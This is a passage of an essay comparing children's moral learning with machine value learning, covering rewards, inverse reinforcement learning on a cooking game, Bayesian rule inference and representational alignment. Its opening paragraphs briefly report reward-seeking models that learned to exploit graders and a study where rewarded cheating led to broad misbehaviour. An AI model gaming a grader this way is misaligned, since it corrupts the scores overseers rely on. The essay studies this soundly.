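None of these studies of trained models discusses children, and comparing the two has an important limit. A sticker is an object in the child's world, which she can see, want, turn down, or decide she is too old for. She can take it as thanks or as a bribe, and the overjustification effect may depend on which. Much of her reward also comes from inside, for example from seeing her friend cheer up, and her parents can't set that reward to zero.

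A training score usually goes to the training program, which uses it to adjust the network's internal numbers, and the model may never see it. The model can't refuse or resent the adjustment, and it doesn't have to want the score for the process to work. A child presumably learns what earns stickers because she wants them. In a reward-seeking model, the learning comes first. Attempts that took the grader into account happened to score well, and training made such attempts more common until the model behaved as if it wanted the grader's approval.

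Children and trained agents are nevertheless similar in how much the circumstances of a reward or punishment affect what they learn. Rewarding children with cubes reduced their helping, but praising them for the same act didn't. Hoffman thought that a threat and an explanation could stop the same misbehaviour but teach opposite lessons. MacDiarmid and colleagues rewarded the same cheats under two descriptions and got one model that misbehaved widely and one that mostly didn't. The difference in the child comes from how she understands what is happening to her, while the model's instructions affect which of its tendencies produce the cheating, and training strengthens those tendencies. Both cases count against the idea that a reward teaches only the behaviour it follows.

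Researchers could run a version of the toddler experiment on machines. They would take a model that already helps people without being asked, and train one copy with a reward for helping and another with the same amount of reward for something unrelated. Then they would use documents like Højmark and colleagues' to convince both copies that nobody grades helping any more, and give them a task they would have to interrupt to help. If the copy rewarded for helping then helped less than the other, the reward would have undermined its inclination to help, much as the cubes seem to have done with the toddlers.

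## Watching people play: an AI that inferred altruism from a cooking game

In the experiments on reward, designers or graders decided what the machine got points for. Children usually have to work out for themselves what the people around them value, and much of their evidence is how those people behave. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) lets a machine attempt the same thing by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied IRL to recordings of two groups of Americans playing a cooking game. The researchers wanted an AI agent to learn each group's typical level of altruism, as a child learns the values of the culture they grow up in.

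The idea came partly from research on toddlers by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, a member of the team. According to the University of Washington's *Can Machines Learn Morality* (2025), he wondered whether AI could learn values by observing and interacting with live people. In a university announcement of the study, he said that children's values are more "caught" than "taught".

### What toddlers make of a failed attempt

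Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, gave 40 children aged 18 months five unfamiliar toys. One was a small dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull, and another was a string of beads that fitted into a cylinder. Ten children first saw an adult complete the action with each toy, such as pulling the dumbbell apart or lowering the beads into the cylinder. Another ten saw him try and fail three times with each toy. For example, his hand slipped off the dumbbell, or the beads landed on the table. Ten more saw him handle the toys in some unrelated way, and the last ten got the toys without a demonstration.

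The children who had only seen the adult fail performed the act he intended in 80% of trials, though they had never seen him do it. Those who had seen him succeed performed it in 76% of trials, and the other two groups did so in 20% and 24%.

In a second experiment, 60 children watched either a person or a pair of mechanical pincers slip off the ends of the dumbbell. Afterwards, 60% of those who watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the pincers. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age already understand people, but not machines, as having goals.

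Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, suspected that the toys themselves suggested what to do. Seeing beads touch the rim of a cylinder, for example, could lead a child to put them inside, whatever the adult intended. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 19-month-olds and added a group that saw each toy before and after the act, with the act itself hidden by a screen. Within the twenty seconds allowed, these children performed the intended act in 48% of trials, about as often as the children who saw failed attempts (54%). When Huang and colleagues counted only each child's first action, the figure was 60% after a successful demonstration, 32% after a failed one and 26% after a hidden one. Children who had understood the adult's goal might have been expected to perform the intended act first.

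This weakens Meltzoff's conclusion, but each group had only ten children. Those behind the screen also saw the finished result, which the children watching failures never did, so the two groups could have reached similar scores in different ways. The toys' properties also don't easily explain the result with the pincers, because the dumbbell moved in much the same way in both demonstrations.

### Fruit for a stranger

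The other strand of child research is about giving. Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020), in *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, tested 96 toddlers aged 19 months. For half the children, an experimenter dropped a piece of fruit onto a tray near the child, apparently by accident, and reached for it without success. For the other half, he threw the fruit onto the tray on purpose and didn't reach for it. He never asked for the fruit or thanked anyone for it.

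In the first experiment, 14 of 24 children gave fruit to the man who was reaching, and 1 of 24 gave it to the man who wasn't. For the second, Barragan and colleagues asked other parents to bring their children just before a meal or snack. Nine of 24 children still gave fruit to the man who was reaching, and none of the other 24 gave any to the man who wasn't. Of the 23 children who gave the reaching man something across the two experiments, 10 gave him all four pieces they were offered.

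*The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* classifies this as helping rather than food sharing, because the task closely resembles those in which toddlers hand back a dropped pen. That seems right, but a hungry child gives up more by handing back a strawberry than by handing back a pen.

Children with siblings gave more often, and so did children from Asian or Hispanic and Latino families, whose cultures Barragan and colleagues classed as valuing connectedness highly. They estimated the difference by family background at about 31 percentage points. That estimate rests on very few children, since only six of the 96 were Hispanic or Latino and four were Asian, with another 14 of more than one race. About half of any such group would have met the man who didn't reach, and hardly anyone gave him anything. Barragan and colleagues urged caution about the estimate, partly because they had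 no information on family income. The University of Washington left out that caution when it announced the AI study and described the difference as an established finding.

Barragan and colleagues also didn't observe what the toddlers had seen at home, so their results are compatible with toddlers learning to give by watching their families but aren't direct evidence of it.

### From behaviour to a reward function

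The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the IRL problem in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts their two motives. They thought reinforcement learning might be a good model of how people and animals learn, and they wanted a way to get a reward function for a machine that had to do a job well. They noted that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a list of what to do in each situation.

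A typical IRL system works like this:

1. Designers choose *features*, which are measurable facts about a situation, such as whether there is an onion in the pot.
2. They record *trajectories*, the sequences of situations and actions that people go through.
3. The system gives each feature a provisional *weight*. The reward for a situation is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.
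4. The system works out how an agent seeking that reward would behave.
5. It compares this with what people did, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats the last two steps until the behaviour matches.
6. The agent then pursues the fitted reward in new situations.

Suppose a player holding an onion can either put it in her own pot or give it to someone else, and she gives away one onion in five. Give "onion in my pot" a weight of 2, and let *w* be the unknown weight of "onion for the other player". Many IRL methods assume that people choose an option more often the better its reward, but not every time. In this case:

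probability of giving = e^*w* / (e^2 + e^*w*)

If the system starts with *w* = 2, it predicts that she gives away 50% of her onions. She actually gives away 20%, so the prediction is too high by 0.3. The system lowers *w* by that amount, to 1.7, which brings the prediction down to 43%. After many corrections, *w* settles at about 0.61 and the prediction at 20%.

The agent can now deal with a choice that the player never faced. Suppose it can put one onion in its own pot or give two away at once. Giving two away is worth 2 × 0.61, or about 1.23, and the agent will do it 32% of the time. A program that had only memorised "give away one in five" could not work out how the second onion should affect the choice.

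### The unequal kitchens

Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 adults online in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. They chose these groups because earlier research described Latinos as more collectivist on average and White Americans as more individualist. The participants played 60-second rounds of a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a player puts three onions in a pot to make soup, then delivers it for 10 points.

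Two cooks worked in adjoining kitchens, and the one on the right had to walk much further for onions. The cook on the left could help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but that left less time to make soup. In rounds 1 and 3 the participant had the easier kitchen. Participants didn't know that the other cook was a computer program. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

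In round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant, but people varied a lot within each group. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, both larger than the 0.10 gap between the averages.

In round 2 the participants moved to the harder kitchen. Half of them, chosen at random, had a neighbour who left onions on the bridge for them, and half had a neighbour who never did. When they returned to the easier kitchen for round 3, those who had received help shared roughly twice as much per soup as they had in round 1. The others shared about as much as before.

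This second result is better evidence than the first about how altruism spreads, because the participants who got help were chosen at random. It also differs a little from the observational learning Bandura studied. The participants had seen generosity but had also benefited from it, so they may have been returning a favour. Children in a generous family are in the same position, since the people they watch sharing often share with them.

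### Agents that learned from the players

Oliveira and colleagues trained their agents only on data from round 1. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short pieces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. In 476 of them, about 16%, the player put the onion on the bridge. The researchers fitted one reward function to the Latino players' pieces and another to the White players'. For comparison, they fitted a third to the pieces in which a player shared the onion and a fourth to those in which a player kept it.

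They used a small neural network, rather than simple weights, to compute the reward from 18 numbers. These covered the agent's position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove, the direction it was facing, whether it was on the shortest path to the stove, and four yes-or-no facts about where the onions were. The system repeatedly trained an agent to seek the current reward, counted how often the agent encountered each situation, and corrected the network wherever those counts differed from people's.

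To compare the four results, Oliveira and colleagues defined a Sharing Ratio. They took a path that ends in sharing and a path that ends in cooking, rescaled the reward at each step, and averaged over the steps:

average reward of a path = (sum of the rescaled rewards) / (number of steps)

Sharing Ratio = (average reward of the sharing path) / (average reward of the cooking path)

If the steps of the sharing path score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 (an average of 0.4) and the steps of the cooking path score 0.6, 0.8 and 1 (an average of 0.8), the Sharing Ratio is 0.5. The ratio measures how attractive the fitted reward makes sharing, not how many onions the agent gives away.

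As expected, the agent that had learned only from sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the one trained on Latino players, the one trained on White players, and the one that had learned only from keeping. Both groups' reward functions put a high value on onions in the pot, but the Latino players' function put more value on an onion on the bridge and on the other cook having one. Being able to inspect the rewards like this is an advantage over large language models, whose values nobody can inspect in this way.

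Oliveira and colleagues then tried the same rewards, without retraining, in six kitchens with different layouts. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. The agent trained on Latino players had the higher Sharing Ratio in all six.

The last test replaced onions with money. At every step an agent could keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent. Both had unpredictable expenses, and the richer agent's pay was only slightly more than its expenses on average, so it had little to spare. The rewards came from the cooking game:

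| Behaviour the agent learned from | Reward when the other agent has money | Reward when it has money itself |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only | 0 | 1 |
| White players | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino players | 0.27 | 1 |
| Sharing only | 1 | 1 |

An agent also lost a point whenever its own balance fell to zero. After practising the new task by ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent with the Latino players' values donated more often than the one with the White players' values. The agents tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

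### How much of this the agents learned

The money test is the most striking part of the study, but it proves less than it seems to, because the researchers, not the agent, drew the parallel between onions and money. They treated "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource", and carried the weights across. An agent with a weight of 0.27 on another agent's having money will tend to give more than one with a weight of 0.08. The agents did work out for themselves when they could afford to give.

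Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they made this link by hand, and say that children generalise both to variations of a familiar situation and to new kinds of situation. But children work out for themselves much of what the researchers specified for the agent. A girl who has learned to share biscuits has to decide whether to share her pocket money, her toothbrush and her homework answers too, which is closer to learning a rule than to fitting a reward.

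The researchers also chose the 18 numbers the agent could learn from, and these leave out what made the situation unfair. None of them records that the other cook has further to walk or has just called for help. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the fitted rewards may implicitly capture fairness, but it's hard to see how an agent could learn to help people *because* they are worse off when these numbers don't show who is worse off. The recordings also stopped when the player put the onion down, usually before the other cook would have picked it up, so it's unclear what the value on the other cook having an onion reflects. That value became concern for the poorer agent in the money test.

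The difference between the groups is also less secure than the agents' clear ranking suggests. It was statistically significant only in round 1. The round 3 result doesn't refute the earlier one, because half the participants had received help by then, which makes the groups harder to compare. But women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino ones, and men shared more than women in round 1. The effect of gender was about twice as large as that of cultural group. Oliveira and colleagues report that the cultural difference remained in the human data after they accounted for gender, but they trained the agents on each group's recordings without adjusting for it. Some of what the "Latino" agent learned may therefore reflect the higher proportion of men in its training data.

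All of the players were adults. Children do learn from adults, but the study had no children watching the games. One experiment found a difference in giving among toddlers and another found one among adults, but neither followed a child from watching to giving. Nor did anyone check whether a child who watched these games would learn the same values as the agents.

Standard IRL would also have trouble inferring what an adult was trying to do from his failed attempts, as Meltzoff's toddlers did. An IRL system assumes that people mostly do what brings them the most reward. If it saw an adult drop the beads beside the cylinder on all three tries, it would probably infer that he wanted them on the table. Its designers could add a feature for how close the beads came to the cylinder, but then they would have done part of the interpreting. And the system would fit a reward to the mechanical pincers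 as readily as to a person, whereas the toddlers treated the two very differently.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Even with perfect recordings, behaviour never determines a single reward function. In the example of the player who gives away one onion in five, weights of 3 and 1.61 fit exactly as well as 2 and 0.61, because only the difference between the two weights affects the prediction for that choice. But in the new choice, the agent gives away two onions 56% of the time with the first pair of weights and 32% with the second.

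*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states exactly which rewards an observer cannot tell apart, assuming the same kind of imperfect choice. Two such rewards can differ in any way in situations the player never reaches. They can also differ by potential shaping, which assigns a number, the potential, to every situation. At each step, it adds the potential of the present situation to the reward and subtracts the expected potential of the next one. Each step adds back, on average, what the previous step subtracted, so over a whole game only the potential of the starting situation is left. The player can't change the starting situation, so the shaping has no effect on what the player should do.

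This cancelling depends on where each action leads. In a kitchen with a different layout, the same step leads somewhere else, and the extra amounts may no longer cancel. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a reward learned in one fixed environment therefore carries over only to environments that work similarly enough. Oliveira and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by assuming that only 18 inputs mattered, but people had played only in the original kitchen. Nobody knows whether Latino and White players would have behaved as the agents did in the six new kitchens.

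The ambiguity matters morally as well as mathematically, because different motives can produce the same minute of play. A player who puts an onion on the bridge may care about the other cook, think the kitchens unfair, expect a favour in return, or just want the calls for help to stop. Players weren't paid for each soup, so some may have shared because they didn't care much about winning. These motives would lead to different decisions about giving money to a stranger who doesn't ask.

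Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how misleading a single choice can be. A driver can take a short route through a congested city or a longer one by motorway. Each route has a (negative) score for time and another for fuel, and this driver cares twice as much about time:

| Route | Time | Fuel | 2 × time + fuel |
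|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, even though it is slower, because it saves so much fuel. Someone watching could easily conclude that this driver cares more about fuel than time.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to avoid such mistakes by splitting the problem in two. Their system first learns what each value means from experts' judgments of how much better one course of action serves that value than another. It then uses IRL to find how much weight a particular person gives each value. Comparisons help because they include the options people turn down. If someone always chooses *a* over *b* and *c*, watching them will never reveal whether they prefer *b* to *c*. But the method needs a list of the relevant values in advance, and it assumes that everyone understands those values similarly and acts on them rationally.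 The researchers tested it only on simulated firefighters and drivers.

Another remedy is to watch the same person in several environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a proof that, if the environments work differently enough, the fitted reward will carry over to new ones even though part of it remains unknown. For the cooking game, researchers could watch each person in kitchens where sharing is easy, where it requires a sacrifice, where the other cook is better off and where nobody calls for help. Children get similar variety without anyone arranging it, because they see their parents at home, in shops and with strangers.

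Oliveira and colleagues recommend checking more directly, by having Latino and White participants play the money game and seeing whether they behave as the agents did. They cite a study of Maasai men in East Africa, who played a trust game differently when it was presented in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving. Because the way a game is presented can change how generously people play it, one minute of making soup is limited evidence of a culture's values.

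### What an average leaves out

Even an agent that matched its group's average perfectly can behave quite unlike the group's members. Suppose everyone in one community gives away one onion in five, while in another, one person in five gives away every onion and the rest give none. If everyone handles the same number of onions, the pooled recordings from the two communities show the same rate of giving. An agent that learned only that rate would give away one onion in five, as everyone in the first community does but nobody in the second. Players who picked up more onions also had more influence in the real recordings.

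Rao, the senior researcher on the *Overcooked* study, suggested in the University of Washington announcement that a company could fine-tune a model to a culture's values before using it there. If people within a culture differ as much as the players did, such a model would be wrong about many of them. It would also learn the culture's faults. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pick up prejudice this way, as children do from watching adults, and suggest filtering what it learns and does. The filters could not come from the behaviour the agent observed, so part of the system would again be top-down.

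*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single average with several. Members of a simulated society compare pairs of behaviours, and the system uses their choices to group members with similar priorities and learn a way of acting for each group. In one test, 15 simulated firefighters had five ways of balancing professional caution against saving lives at all costs. The system usually sorted them into four groups and predicted about 97% of their preferences. In a driving task with 28 agents and 14 sets of priorities, it found between four and six groups and predicted about 91% of preferences.

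This is a clear improvement on treating a society as one person, though real people may not divide so neatly. It is also less like how a child learns, since a child mostly watches and can't ask everyone in the neighbourhood to fill in comparisons. But a child has information that the recordings of the cooking game lack, such as which of her relatives share and what the rest of the family says about those who don't.

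## Inferring moral rules from a few examples

A father scolds his son three times in one week, for throwing a toy, for stepping on one and for dropping one in the bath. He never explains exactly what the rule is, and all three scoldings fit two different rules. The boy may only have to avoid damaging toys himself, or he may also have to protect them from other damage, by bringing them in when it rains and keeping them away from the dog.

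Many moral rules forbid us to do something without requiring us to stop others from doing it. We think it is wrong to break a promise, for example, but we don't usually think we have to stop other people from breaking theirs. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues asked how children could learn such distinctions from limited and ambiguous evidence. Other researchers had traced the distinctions to emotional reactions or to an inborn moral grammar, similar to the inborn grammar the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed for language. Nichols and colleagues thought children might instead be making sound statistical inferences without realising it.

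### The size principle

May (2023) explains the idea with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random, and rolls it twelve times. Every roll is below 6. Any of the dice could have produced this result, but a ten-sided die would have landed on 6 or more about half the time, so the six-sided die is about 460 times as probable as the ten-sided one.

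The *size principle* generalises this. When several hypotheses fit the evidence and each is contained in the next, the evidence favours the smallest. Suppose the narrow rule about toys forbids 4 kinds of act, all of them ways of damaging a toy. The wide rule forbids 8, the same 4 and another 4 that consist of letting damage happen. If each example is equally likely to be any of the acts that the rule forbids, then:

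probability of the examples = (1 / number of kinds of act)^(number of examples)

For the boy's three examples, this comes to (1/4)^3 = 1/64 under the narrow rule and (1/8)^3 = 1/512 under the wide one. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by (8/4)^3 = 8 to 1. Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the *priors*, the probabilities the learner gave the two rules before seeing any examples. If the boy thought them equally probable at first, the probability of the narrow rule is now 8/9. If he had thought the wide rule eight times as probable, he would now think them equally probable. A single telling-off for leaving a toy in the rain would eliminate the narrow rule, which doesn't forbid that.

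The derivation depends on how the examples arise. A die roll is random, but a father may comment only on what he happens to see, and a boy who throws a toy is easier to notice than one who fails to stop the dog. If the father would have given the same three reprimands under either rule, they are equally probable under both, and the boy should learn nothing from them about which rule is right. So the size principle applies to children only to the extent that adults would mention failures to prevent harm if their rules covered them.

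### What people inferred

*Learning social rules*, a 2016 post on the blog Judgment Misguided, describes how Nichols and colleagues tested how people infer rules from examples. The researchers showed people examples of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome. People then applied the rule to similar acts, but not to someone who failed to prevent the outcome. They counted such failures as violations only if the examples included some.

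These participants were adults, and a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough for them to infer a narrow rule, according to *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017). The size principle can't fully explain this. If the narrow rule covers 4 kinds of act and the broad rule covers 8, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so people must have expected a narrow rule from the start.

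Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation too. Someone who has learned many rules, nearly all against doing things, will reasonably expect the next one to be against doing something as well. Philosophers call such a belief about what rules are generally like an *overhypothesis*. Ayars and Nichols taught some participants three rules that forbade allowing an outcome, and others three rules that forbade only producing it. When both groups then learned a new rule, the first group was more likely to think that it also forbade allowing the outcome. The effect was stronger after three such rules than after one.

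Learners also need a way to judge acts that no rule covers. In the experiments in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), people who had learned what was forbidden assumed that everything else was allowed, while people who had learned what was allowed assumed that everything else was forbidden. People who had learned one rule of each kind tended to assume that other acts were allowed, though less so if an act might cause harm.

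### Hibbles and Glerks

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested children as well as adults on a different question about scope, whether a rule applies to everyone or only to one group. They told 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight about an island where, in most versions of the story, two kinds of creature lived, Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each kind wore a ribbon. A video picked out four ribbon-wearers, all of the same kind, and labelled each one "This is against the rule." Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer of the other kind was also breaking the rule.

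Here the size principle makes a precise prediction. If the four rule-breakers are all Glerks, and Glerks make up only 20% of the island, that would be a remarkable coincidence under a rule for everyone. If Glerks make up 80%, it would be unremarkable. This table gives how often a learner with equal priors should apply the rule to the other kind, and how often people did:

| Rule-breakers' share of the island | Prediction | Adults | Children |
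|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

As predicted, the adults and the seven- and eight-year-olds restricted the rule to one group more often when that group was small. The five- and six-year-olds mostly applied it to everyone regardless of group size, although size had some effect on the rules they stated in their own words. A popular rival theory holds that people automatically assume a group's norms apply only within the group. It can't explain why group size mattered, and the youngest children tended to apply the rule to everyone instead.

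Partington and colleagues conclude that people reason in a Bayesian way but start with a prior in favour of rules for everyone. Their figures make this doubtful, at least in its simplest form. If the share of adults giving an answer reflects how probable adults thought it was, the 20% result requires a prior that makes a rule for everyone about 240 times as probable as a rule for one group. The 80% result requires a ratio of only about 2 to 1, so no single prior fits both. The results agree much better if people treated the four examples as little more than one, which would be sensible, since one experimenter chose all four and showed them in a row. If so, people do follow the size principle, but they learn much less from each extra example than the formula implies.

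### Learning a rule and seeing its point

*Learning social rules* raises a more general objection to this research. It is reasonable to learn an arbitrary rule as narrowly as the examples suggest, but moral rules shouldn't be arbitrary. Someone who asks what a rule is for can extend it to other cases where it would serve the same purpose, and criticise it where it doesn't serve one. A law that lets men but not women vote is open to this criticism, because it is hard to think of a purpose that would justify the difference. A learner who inferred only the law's scope from examples would learn it correctly and see nothing wrong with it.

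The boy with the toys could ask the same question, since if his father's concern is that toys are expensive, it makes no difference whether the boy breaks one or watches the dog do it. May points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as not paying a debt or forgetting a birthday. Nichols's theory can account for these, since children who are scolded for omissions will infer wider rules. But as May says, the evidence in this theory is mostly what parents and society treat as a violation, which isn't always a good guide to what is wrong.

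### Inferring how much people care about others

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a model of how people trade off one person's welfare against another's, in which learners can come to reject what they were taught. A "moral theory" here is a set of weights on six principles, which give a person reason to care about themselves, their family, their group, all people, those they have a mutual relationship with, and members of a wider cooperative community. How much someone values another person is the sum of the weights on the principles that apply, plus any special attachment.

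Take a woman called Ruth, who puts 0.3 on herself, 0.4 on family, 0.2 on her group and 0.1 on all people. She has no special attachments:

| Person | Principles that apply | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Her sister | family, group, all people | 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| A neighbour | group, all people | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
| A foreigner | all people | 0.1 |

If Ruth can give either 10 units of welfare to her sister or 20 to the neighbour, the options are worth 7 and 6 to her, so she will usually choose her sister. If the neighbour would get 30 instead, that option is worth 9 to her, so she will usually choose the neighbour. Someone who watches both choices can infer that she values her sister's welfare between two and three times as much as the neighbour's.

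This is much like inverse reinforcement learning, but the weights belong to kinds of relationship, so they apply to people the learner has never seen Ruth deal with. A learner that sees she favours her sister can guess how she will treat a brother. The model is also *hierarchical*, meaning that the learner estimates the average weights of each group along with those of its members. If most people in Ruth's village put family first, the learner will expect the next villager it observes to do so too.

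Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. The learner mostly saw the choices of its own relatives and group. Its estimates of their weights soon became accurate, but its estimates for the other group remained uncertain. The researchers call the evidence sparse, but their simulations used 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observed decisions. A child may realistically see that many while growing up, but it is far more than a few examples.

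### How attachment changes a learner's own values

A child can know what other people value without valuing the same things. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two motives that could lead a child to adopt other people's values.

The first, *external alignment*, is a wish to share the values of the people one cares about. The learner picks the weights that minimise:

sum over people of (how much the learner values the person) × (squared difference between their weights and the learner's)

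The result is a weighted average. Suppose a girl values her mother at 3 and a neighbour at 1, and the mother gives the girl's group a weight of 0.1 while the neighbour gives it 0.5. The girl will settle on a weight of (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.2. Because she gives the group some weight, she starts to care about its other members, and their values begin to influence hers. She ends up with nearly the same weights as her mother if her attachment to her mother is strong enough, and otherwise moves towards the group's average.

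Averaging can't produce values that nobody in the society holds. The model can produce them through *internal alignment*, the learner's wish for her principles to agree with her feelings. If Ruth becomes close friends with the foreigner, she will care about him far more than the 0.1 her principles give him. She can reduce the discrepancy by putting more weight on all people, but then she will also value every other foreigner more. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with the racial morality he grew up with. They distinguish this kind of change from loving a saint, whose values one can copy, because a person who loves a sinner can go on valuing him only by changing their own principles.

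The same mechanism can make people morally worse. In the simulations, an agent that came to hate one member of another group narrowed its concern to its own group. People can also resolve a conflict between a friendship and their principles without changing the principles, by treating the friend as an exception or letting the friendship fade.

### Change across generations

In a further set of simulations, each generation learned from the behaviour of the one before. The first generation cared mostly about family and group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then varied how many learners formed an attachment to someone besides their caregiver:

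- If 5% formed one with an agent chosen at random, values hardly changed.
- If 15% did, the society eventually came to favour impartial principles, but only after many generations.
- If 25% did, impartial principles were dominant after three generations.

When agents became attached mainly to those they met often, who usually belonged to their own group, change took about ten generations even at the 25% rate. Without internal alignment, there was little or no change, whatever the rate. So the model can explain why new generations sometimes reject the morality of older ones, which social learning theories usually don't explain. It also predicts that change will be slow where groups live apart.

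In simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, once a society had become impartial, new attachments within groups did not reverse the change. The researchers call this a "moral ratchet". But these simulations included only positive attachments. The researchers had already found that hatred could narrow an individual's concern, so the ratchet may not hold in a society with feuds or wars.

All of these results come from simulations with no human participants, but some outside evidence fits the model. May points out that American attitudes towards gay people changed quickly, and he thinks an important reason was that people discovered that relatives and friends they already loved were gay. This looks a lot like internal alignment. However, attitudes changed in many age groups at once, so adults must have been revising their values, whereas the simulated changes came from each new generation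 of learners.

### Giving a machine a human sense of similarity

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest building machines that learn the same way, starting with broad principles and learning from people how much weight to give each one. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) adapts the model for self-driving cars, which would learn from human judgments how to weigh the features of a dilemma.

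Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied an earlier step, how a machine decides which acts are alike. They imagine a household robot that steals a sweet and is told off. The robot should infer that it mustn't do other things its owner considers harmful, ideally before trying them. It can do this only if it groups acts roughly as its owner does. The researchers call this agreement *representational alignment*, and measure it by asking people and machines how similar various things are and correlating the answers.

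Researchers wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". Two hundred people judged how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 for morality or for one of nine other qualities, such as fairness, honesty and compassion. A simple learning program then received a fixed table of similarities from one of 20 language models. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions, received a score close to the human rating, and used the similarities to update its predictions for other actions. It practised on 25 actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

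On these unfamiliar actions, programs whose measures of similarity were more human-like chose better. For morality, representational alignment had a correlation of 0.63 with the average rating of the chosen actions and −0.69 with the number of bad choices (those rated below 50). The results were similar for the other nine qualities except how difficult an action is, perhaps because that varies so much from person to person.

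The evidence that learning was safer is more mixed. While practising on morality, the better-aligned programs made slightly more bad choices (a correlation of 0.14), as they did with compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues found that these programs chose actions rated just below 50 more often, but those rated near 0 far less often. That seems safer, though not by the measure they had planned to use. Their evidence that learning was faster comes from separate simulations with invented ratings, because every program in the main experiment had the same 1,000 steps. In those simulations, programs with accurate similarities learned sooner, while programs with very inaccurate ones did worse than a program that ignored similarity.

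A control experiment shows how much a program's starting point can matter. Wynn and colleagues gave one program the human similarity judgments and another a table based on the length of each description. The second program would treat "Pick up illegal items at the post office" and "Wear a scary costume to the costume party" as nearly identical. Both programs received feedback from the same human ratings, but while learning morality, the second made 594 bad choices in 1,000 and the first made 38. The comparison is extreme, since nobody would build a robot that judged acts by the length of their descriptions.

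Wynn and colleagues also let nine language models choose actions directly. The models averaged fewer than three bad choices in 1,000 steps, and most averaged fewer than one. Representational alignment made little difference in this test (its correlation with the average rating was 0.1), presumably because the models' training had already taught them which actions people approve of. The 50 actions were fairly simple, and the raters were all English-speaking internet users in the United States.

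### Where the hypotheses and priors come from

Every learner in this section starts with something its examples don't provide. The boy with the toys must already have thought of both rules and have a way to count kinds of act. If throwing a toy hard and throwing it gently are different kinds, the narrow rule covers more than 4 kinds, and the odds change. Wynn and colleagues' programs need the table of similarities.

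Partington and colleagues explain why a learner can't avoid this by treating all possible rules as equally probable. The smallest rule that fits the examples forbids exactly those acts and nothing else, so the size principle would always favour it and the learner would never generalise. Overhypotheses help because a learner can base its expectations about a new rule on rules it already knows. But it must have interpreted those earlier rules somehow, and it must have been able to consider "what rules are usually like" as something to learn about.

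Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge how much they built into their learner, which starts with the six principles and information about who is related to whom and who belongs to which group. They leave open whether children are born with these principles or construct them from something more basic. In a summary of his thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, Kleiman-Weiner (2019) argues that what children perceive contains no explicitly moral information, and that the mind compensates for this by representing other people as having minds and motives of their own.

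A language model is a poor test of theories about children because it can get much of its starting point from text, which is full of explicitly moral information. May suggests that if AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions children learn in, their failure would be evidence against Nichols's theory. Success would also be informative, but only if the system hadn't already read millions of moral judgments.

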